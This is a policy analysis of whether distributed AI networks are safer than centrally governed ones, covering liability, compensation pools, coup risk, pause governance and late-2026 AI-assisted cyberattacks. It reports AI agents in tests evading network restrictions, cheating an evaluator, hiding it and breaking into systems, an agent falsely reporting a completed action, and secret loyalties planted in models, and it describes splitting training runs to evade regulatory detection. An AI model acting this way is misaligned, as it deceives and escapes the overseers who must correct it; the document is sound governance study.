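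A developer who wants to avoid attention could instead rent computers from many cloud companies, a practice that Kryś and colleagues call compute structuring. If a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP were split equally among 25 companies, each would see only 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. The developer's legal duties would stay the same, because the threshold applies to the whole model, but the run would be harder to detect. Cloud companies might notice machines that regularly exchange large amounts of data with the same outside addresses, but they would have to share information to see the whole pattern. The nodes that trained INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could space the exchanges further apart to disguise them.

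In the second case, many owners train a model together over the internet. The total computation is often easy to estimate from the model's size and the amount of training text, but finding the participants is harder. A node with eight data-centre chips, as in the Covenant run, may appear in a cloud company's records, but a home gaming card won't. This case matters less for now because Covenant-72B used only about a twentieth of the computation at which the law presumes systemic risk.

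Kryś and colleagues recommend better ways to detect compute structuring, including identity checks on cloud customers, monitoring of workloads and mechanisms built into chips. They want governments setting export controls to consider the speed of chips' memory and of the connections between chips in the same server, as well as the chips themselves. They also call for research into how much computing power small owners could pool and how far training over the internet can keep up with data centres. Epoch AI has since estimated both. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene at all if jointly trained models remain well behind the leading ones and society can defend itself against misuse.

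INTELLECT-2 suggests that reinforcement learning could weaken the case for relying on large sites because it needs less communication. But an Epoch AI researcher quoted in Transformer stressed how uncertain this was.

### Whom to hold answerable

The table compares the parties that a court or legislature might make responsible for a distributed AI. It also includes two possible substitutes for liability, a bond and an insurance pool that collects contributions from many parties and pays victims.

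| Party | What it could change | What liability would discourage | Could a bond or pool stand in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component owners | Their own data, model or agent | Small and volunteer owners, who could not survive a large claim | Yes; a bond for small claims and a pool for large ones |
| Protocol developers | The shared rules, if owners install the new version | Publishing open code, and maintaining it afterwards | A pool, if the protocol collects fees |
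| Validators | Which components earn money | Scoring components on difficult subjects | A bond, since they already commit stake |
| Hosting and payment firms | Whether a node stays online or receives payment | Serving unusual but lawful customers | Seldom necessary, since most can pay claims themselves |
| Users | What they ask, believe and repeat | Asking legitimate questions | Rarely; a pool would make users pay for faults they can't fix |

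No single party should be liable for every harm. Component owners should usually be held liable first, because each can correct a fault directly. But the victim can find the owner of the interface or agent that delivers the final answer, which is an important reason to hold that owner liable. That owner also chooses the other components and can demand signed receipts, bonds and names from their owners. Making it liable for the whole answer would give it good reason to demand them. Small interfaces might close as a result, leaving the business to a few large companies that can afford lawyers. A legislature could reduce this risk by capping the liability of small interfaces whose components all belong to an insurance pool.

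Protocol developers deserve more protection when they only publish code that others are free to change. A developer who can push an update to every node, however, could fairly be held liable for ignoring a known fault. That liability might tempt developers to give up control just to avoid responsibility, as Ooki's founders tried to do. A court could then ask whether they released the software knowing that it was dangerous and that nobody could repair it.

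Hosting and payment firms can act quickly but usually know little about a dispute. If they were liable for every false statement that passed through their systems, they would probably drop any customer who attracted complaints. It makes more sense to require them to obey court orders, as in the Ooki case, and hold them liable only if they refuse.

### What a pool could and couldn't pay for

A compensation pool is most useful when nobody can trace the fault. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau similarly compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, and insurers fund it through a levy that they pass on to motorists.

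Suppose an AI network answers a billion questions about people each year, and one answer in a million causes an average loss of $50,000. The pool would pay 1,000 claims, or $50 million, so it would need to collect five cents per answer, plus the cost of checking claims. That may be more than an answer costs to produce. The network could charge more for answers that accuse someone of a crime and almost nothing for the rest.

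Each owner's contribution should rise with their record of claims, so that careless owners pay more than careful ones. This works only when the network can trace at least some of the faults. The network would also have to exclude components whose owners don't contribute, because otherwise the cheapest components would be uninsured.

A pool large enough to compensate a thousand people for damaged reputations could not cover the harm from a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals. American nuclear operators share the cost of very large accidents, but there are fewer than 100 reactors, and the government licenses all of them. No one can reliably count the members of a permissionless network, let alone make them all contribute after a disaster.

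### The builder's options

If the builder lives in the EU, her best first step is probably a GDPR claim against the owner of the interface or agent that gave the answer. She could ask for compensation, the names of the other components and a correction. The agent's owner could try to recover the money from the database's owner if signed receipts show that the database confused her with another woman, but would have nobody to recover it from if the agent itself turned two true statements into a false one.

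In the United States she would more likely sue for defamation, and the origin of the error would matter a lot. Section 230, a law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what other people write. The database owner could rely on it for a news report somebody else wrote. The model's owner would have a weaker defence if the model had turned an acquittal into a conviction, because no outside author wrote that. She would probably also have to prove carelessness. In 2025 a court in Georgia rejected a radio host's claim against OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement. One reason was that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it, whereas the man who asked about the builder did believe what he was told.

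If every owner is anonymous or has no money, a court can award damages that the person harmed will never collect. A compensation pool could still pay her if the interface belonged to it and had kept a record of the answer. If the owner of a node abroad ignored the ruling, the report could remain there, although routers and hosting firms within the court's reach could stop helping people find it.

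## Is a distributed AI safer than a centrally governed one?

No compensation fund could make up for the worst harms that people fear from AI, such as an engineered epidemic or a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, so it matters more whether distribution makes these harms less likely. The answer probably differs by harm. Spreading control of an AI among many people makes it harder for a group to rule a country through it, but easier for someone to get help making a virus if a single careless owner can provide that help.

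### The danger of a single owner

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Today even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems could replace those people and obey one leader without question. A developer might also give an AI a secret loyalty that inspectors would struggle to detect, or a few people might reserve for themselves the best AI for weapons, strategy and hacking.

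Power could also concentrate through the economy. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which a few companies in the United States and China absorb much of the world's energy, logistics and other industries, then merge with their countries' security services. They could punish a country by cutting off essential software. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, and the scenario depends on advanced AI remaining expensive and hard for rivals to copy.

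Separate owners make a seizure of power harder if the plotters need all of them. Suppose that a plot has a 10% chance of corrupting any one organisation. If five independent organisations all have to take part, its chance of success is

0.1^5 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

If three of the five are enough, the chance is about 0.9%, still much lower than 10%. But the organisations may not be independent. If all five use the same base model, corrupting its developer is enough if the developer gives the model a secret loyalty. Ownership can also be more concentrated than it looks, as in Bittensor, where a few wallets hold most of the stake.

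Davidson and colleagues want developers to set rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They don't propose a network without a central authority. A handful of separate organisations could meet these aims, so the threat of a coup is a stronger reason to avoid having one owner than to have millions.

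Distribution would also let a Catholic hospital and a secular one each run an AI that reflects its own values, whereas a single company's model gives all its users that company's view of disputed moral questions. A network can also survive the loss of a member. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every user lost the model within hours, but a network built on several base models would have lost only one of them.

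A central operator can also have the power to stop an AI but not realise that it should. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

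### Buterin's case for defensive technology

In *d/acc* (2025), the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing technology quickly but favouring the kinds that help people protect themselves over the kinds that help them do harm. For example, a government could try to prevent engineered epidemics by watching everyone with a biology laboratory, but it would need sweeping powers that it might abuse. Better air filters in schools and offices would slow an epidemic without giving anyone such powers.

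This is a stronger argument than a general claim that decentralisation is safe, because Buterin specifies which technologies to spread. It works less well for a general-purpose AI, which can help with both attack and defence. According to a summary of his essay by the cryptocurrency site Coinlive, Buterin also proposes making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable, and creating a way to impose a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware. The chips would need regular authorisation from several international bodies, which could withhold it in an emergency. So even a leading advocate of decentralisation would keep a way to halt the world's largest computers, though he would divide control of it among several bodies.

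### Goertzel's seven hinges

In August 2026 Goertzel published a detailed argument that a distributed AGI is the best protection against catastrophe. He was responding to Anthropic, which wanted the world to have the option of pausing AI development, and to OpenAI, which wanted the United States to stay ahead while strengthening its defences. He thinks both companies mistake one part of the solution for the whole. In his view, the safety of any arrangement depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges, and his own system, Hyperon running on the blockchain ASI:Chain, does well on all of them. He has a lot to gain if people accept this argument, and he acknowledges having his "own horse in the AGI race".

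If the first AGI needs giant computers that only a few companies and governments can afford, governments can use that need as a chokepoint, by finding those computers and limiting their use. Goertzel expects AGI to run on ordinary, scattered machines, because Hyperon's methods don't need huge data centres. So far, the leading companies are betting heavily on huge data centres. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Goertzel is optimistic that Hyperon will soon outperform large language models in important ways, but it hasn't done so yet. If it does, it will help to remove the chokepoint. Goertzel treats that loss as inevitable, although it would partly result from his own decision to build Hyperon.

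Observability means being able to tell what an AI is doing, including whether it has rewritten itself. People can read the steps of Hyperon's logical reasoner, whereas they mostly have to infer a language model's aims from its behaviour. But Hyperon also contains neural networks, and nobody could read millions of logical steps a day without help. Goertzel's plan to prevent copying would also hide the part of the system that chooses each step, the part an inspector would most want to see. One reader of his post suggested checking results instead, which would also work for a closed AI. That reader's AI had reported completing an action that never happened, and a separate program caught the error by checking whether anything had changed.

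Takeoff is the speed at which AI improves once it starts improving itself. If the improvement is gradual, being first is mainly a commercial advantage, but if it is sudden, the leader might control everyone's future. Goertzel doesn't claim to know which will happen. He claims only that people could follow Hyperon's improvements more easily. A sudden takeoff would make a single owner much more dangerous, but it would also leave a network's owners little time to agree on a response.

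The safety of a distributed AI depends partly on its forkability, meaning whether someone can take a copy and run it alone. Goertzel thinks a copy of Hyperon would lose most of its value without the network's shared knowledge, reputations and trading partners. He concedes that a determined state might rebuild enough of these to make the copy useful.

Goertzel uses "lead-scaling" to mean that a network should keep pulling ahead of any breakaway group because more participants make it improve faster. In training runs to date, computing power has mattered more than the number of participants. xAI used about 1,000 times as much computation for Grok 4 as Covenant AI's many contributors used for Covenant-72B. Even a lead in general ability may not be enough to keep people safe. Goertzel imagines terrorists using an AI a tenth as capable as the network to make a biological weapon.

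Whether a distributed AI is safer depends partly on whether early access to a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. This in turn depends on how quickly the harm occurs and spreads, whether anyone can foresee it, whether a remedy exists, whether investigators can trace the attacker, and how fast defenders adapt. Unlike a hacked computer, which engineers can repair, a released biological virus cannot be recalled. Goertzel expects thousands of independent observers to give a network the best available defence, but acknowledges that no design makes biological attacks easy to prevent.

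Good stewardship requires people in charge who want what is good for others and are competent enough to achieve it. Goertzel argues that companies ultimately pursue profit and states pursue dominance, while a network's goals blend those of its participants. He also warns that large token holders can capture a network, a problem he calls unsolved. Competence may be a bigger weakness, since few people vote in existing networks and fewer still could judge a change to an AI's design.

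| Hinge | What the answer depends on | If Goertzel is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Empirical evidence, including whether Hyperon works | Changes the conclusion, because governments could enforce a pause |
| Observability | Mostly his architecture | Removes an advantage over closed companies, but does not make them easier to inspect |
| Takeoff | Empirical evidence | He takes no position on speed; his case weakens if people can't follow Hyperon's improvements |
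| Forkability | Mostly his architecture | Changes the conclusion, because one owner could leave with a dangerous AI |
| Lead-scaling | Empirical evidence, which nobody yet has for Hyperon | Changes the conclusion if a small group can catch up cheaply |
| Offence–defence | Empirical evidence, field by field | Changes the conclusion wherever one attack can do irreversible harm |
| Stewardship | His architecture and how people use it | Changes the conclusion if a few owners take control, since the network would then resemble a company |

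Goertzel's argument is most convincing if anyone will soon be able to run a very powerful AI on ordinary machines, whatever he does. A well-designed network would then probably be safer than millions of unconnected copies. But if powerful AI continues to need enormous data centres, society can still choose to govern it centrally, and he hasn't shown that it should give up that option.

### When one owner is enough

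In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of metal, some glass and a source of electricity. Among billions of people, a few want to destroy a city. Bostrom called this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. He argued that if such a technology exists, civilisation will probably be devastated unless it develops extremely effective policing and global governance. An AI that gave each of its owners the skills of an expert weapons designer might be a black ball.

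If each of n owners independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is one in a million. The chance is then only 0.1% with 1,000 owners, but about 10% with 100,000, 63% with a million, and over 99.99% with ten million. The five organisations in the coup example show the same effect. A plotter has a one-in-100,000 chance of corrupting all five, but a 41% chance of corrupting at least one. Having more owners therefore protects against harms that need many of them to cooperate, but increases the danger of harms that need only one.

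The formula leaves out several things that could make the danger much smaller. Most owners couldn't carry out an attack even if they wanted to, because they lack a laboratory, money or powerful chips, and defenders would stop many of those who tried. We can include both by writing

p = a × c × s,

where a is the chance that an owner attempts an attack, c is the share of such owners who have the means, and s is the chance that an attempt gets past the defences. If a is one in a million and c and s are both 1%, then a million owners together have only a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year.

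Those figures may not stay low. AI could raise c by doing work that now takes a trained team. A defence that stops 99% of attempts would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 independent attempts. Owners who run the same faulty model may also fail together, so their risks aren't independent.

The formula also leaves out the risks that exist without the network. Anyone can already download a strong open-weight model, so a network adds to the danger only if it offers abilities that those models lack. A central company could also cause or enable a catastrophe. If its chance of doing so were 10% a year, it would be about as dangerous as 100,000 owners with a one-in-a-million chance each.

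### What attackers did in late 2026

Cyberattacks provide the best evidence so far of what happens when capable AI is widely available. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used programs that let AI agents search for and exploit weaknesses. Security teams had developed such programs to test their own defences. Attackers combined them with cheap, capable open models, or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. Because such resellers exist, keeping a model on a company's own servers doesn't reliably keep it away from criminals.

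The NCSC found that the agents were fast, thorough and cheap to run, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. They were also noisy and so easy to detect, though later versions might be stealthier. The agency thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This suggests that wide access to these models had mostly harmed organisations that neglected security, and had not yet left well-defended ones unable to protect themselves. But many organisations do neglect security, and the NCSC warned that AI can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

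Defenders benefit from AI too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. The developers of the core of Linux, an operating system that many servers use, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Even so, one of the agency's technology chiefs expected attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defence was not yet mature enough to rely on. One likely reason is that a defender's agent can do serious harm by mistake, for example by shutting down a hospital's computers, whereas an attacker's agent can fail a hundred times with little consequence.

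The NCSC's reassurance may not hold for long. On 1 December it responded to news that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the government's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organisations to install fixes within hours. Many owners take far longer. Some popular websites were still vulnerable to Heartbleed almost two months after a fix came out. Unless owners install fixes much faster, a network of small, independently run nodes will be an easy target.

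### Who could call a pause?

People might want to pause AI development if a new model behaved dangerously and researchers needed time to understand why. A pause gets harder to arrange as the number of developers grows. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all five will agree 59% of the time. With 1,000 owners, even a 99.9% chance of agreement from each gives only a 37% chance that all of them agree. A pause can work without everyone's agreement if the holdouts lack the computing power to continue, so whether it is feasible also depends on Goertzel's chokepoint.

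Competition can also make AI less safe. In 2016 Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team can sacrifice safety for speed and the winner's AI may cause a disaster. Adding teams could increase the danger, because a careful team is more likely to lose to a reckless one. In the model, knowing more about rivals' progress also increased the danger, which is a concern for a network that works in public. A network whose owners all improve one shared system might avoid some of this pressure, but owners who sell competing components would still be tempted to drop safeguards that slow answers or drive away customers.

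Concentration hasn't made a pause easy either. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the heads of the largest AI companies said in September 2026 that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's share filing shows that the company won't slow down by itself, because its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A few companies could at least negotiate together, and governments know where to find them, but the companies might not agree to a pause.

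### Many shareholders and one developer

Bostrom has since proposed a compromise between central control and wide ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that one or more companies develop AGI while people, charities and governments around the world buy their shares. Each company's home government would regulate it and could block unsafe products, but would promise not to seize the company. Foreign rivals might then race less desperately, since they would share the profits and have some say in decisions. If there were only one such company, it could pause to test new safeguards without losing a race.

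Bostrom compares the plan with a project owned by the US government. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Suppose that all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, own equal parts of the national project and everybody else owns nothing. The coefficient is then

1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

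He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares. Inequality under open investment would therefore be slightly lower but still extreme, and people in poor countries would have very little influence. He suggests that public funds and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

However, owning shares isn't the same as controlling a company. Bostrom's example includes shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If a company had only one-vote and 1,000-vote shares, someone with just over 0.1% of all shares, all of them the 1,000-vote kind, could outvote everyone else. He would also like voting power to be widely distributed, but investors may agree to buy shares without it.

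Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 shows how far ownership and control can separate. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, and Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20% of them for ordinary investors. These Class A shares carry one vote each, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October, also creates classes with very different rights:

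| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters, from a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
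| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

If ten million people had bought equal parts of the offering, each would have 98 shares worth about $8,100. All ten million could vote the same way and still lose to the founders' single share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They gain influence if most of the founders can't agree, because the founders' share then votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

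Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this arrangement. Ordinary shareholders might demand faster releases and higher profits, while the trustees, who have no financial interest in the company, are supposed to balance profit against its public mission. The trust and the founders also check each other to some extent. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Owning Class A shares would give people little protection against a small group misusing AI, however many people owned them.

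### Several firms under many authorities

Another compromise leaves the most powerful models with a few companies but makes those companies answer to many outside bodies. The Cosmos Institute calls this arrangement polycentric and traces it to the framers of the US constitution, who divided power so that ambition would "counteract ambition". For example, the institute proposes professional standards that hospitals could enforce by refusing to buy an AI that falls short. It admits that this doesn't end the concentration of AI development, which it accepts partly because large models can do things that small, community-owned ones can't.

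The power to refuse to buy an AI is also much weaker than the power to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. Companies currently build their systems and decide when to release them, while outside evaluators can usually only warn. The researchers want each company to name a person who can stop a system and to test that power under independent observation. In a rocket launch, for example, controllers at each station report in turn, and a single "no-go" is enough to delay the launch.

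The formula used to argue against having many owners also supports giving many people a veto. If each of ten inspectors independently has a 20% chance of blocking a dangerous release, at least one will block it about 89% of the time. But if each also has a 5% chance of blocking a safe release by mistake, about 40% of safe releases will be delayed. A sensible rule might let one inspector impose a short delay and require several to extend it.

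Countries could share a veto too. Bostrom describes data centres that keep running only while enough countries send them signed messages. With 30 countries and a minimum of 11 messages, the data centres would halt if 20 or more countries stopped sending them. He proposes this to discourage the US government from seizing a company with foreign investors, but it could also enforce a safety pause. It would distribute the power to stop an AI without giving every country a copy, but it wouldn't stop models already running elsewhere.

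### The facts that would decide it

Whether a distributed AI is safer depends largely on how much harm one person can do with a model several months behind the best. If such a model mainly helps criminals break into neglected computers, improving security makes more sense than restricting who may own AI. But if it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, even a few thousand unsupervised owners may be too many. Cyber tests like the AI Security Institute's measure part of this potential harm, but testers also need to find out which practical obstacles remain after the AI gives its advice.

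Defence depends largely on whether most people fix a weakness before attackers exploit it. Well-run organisations were apparently still ahead of attackers in November 2026. In biology, defence depends on how quickly health authorities can detect an outbreak and produce a vaccine, and a delay of even a few months could lead to millions of deaths.

The danger of concentrating control of AI depends on how long a leading company keeps its lead and whether its AI could replace the people who might refuse an illegal order. If rivals catch up within months, it will be hard to turn an AI lead into lasting political power. If AI that improves itself stretches the lead to several years, a coup becomes much easier, but so does pausing development, because the leader could stop without being overtaken.

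If an AI is easy to copy, one company is less likely to take over, but one owner is more likely to carry out an attack. The safer arrangement may therefore depend on the kind of AI. Many people could safely own an AI that drafts contracts or translates books, but one that can design viruses should probably stay with a few organisations that others can inspect and stop.
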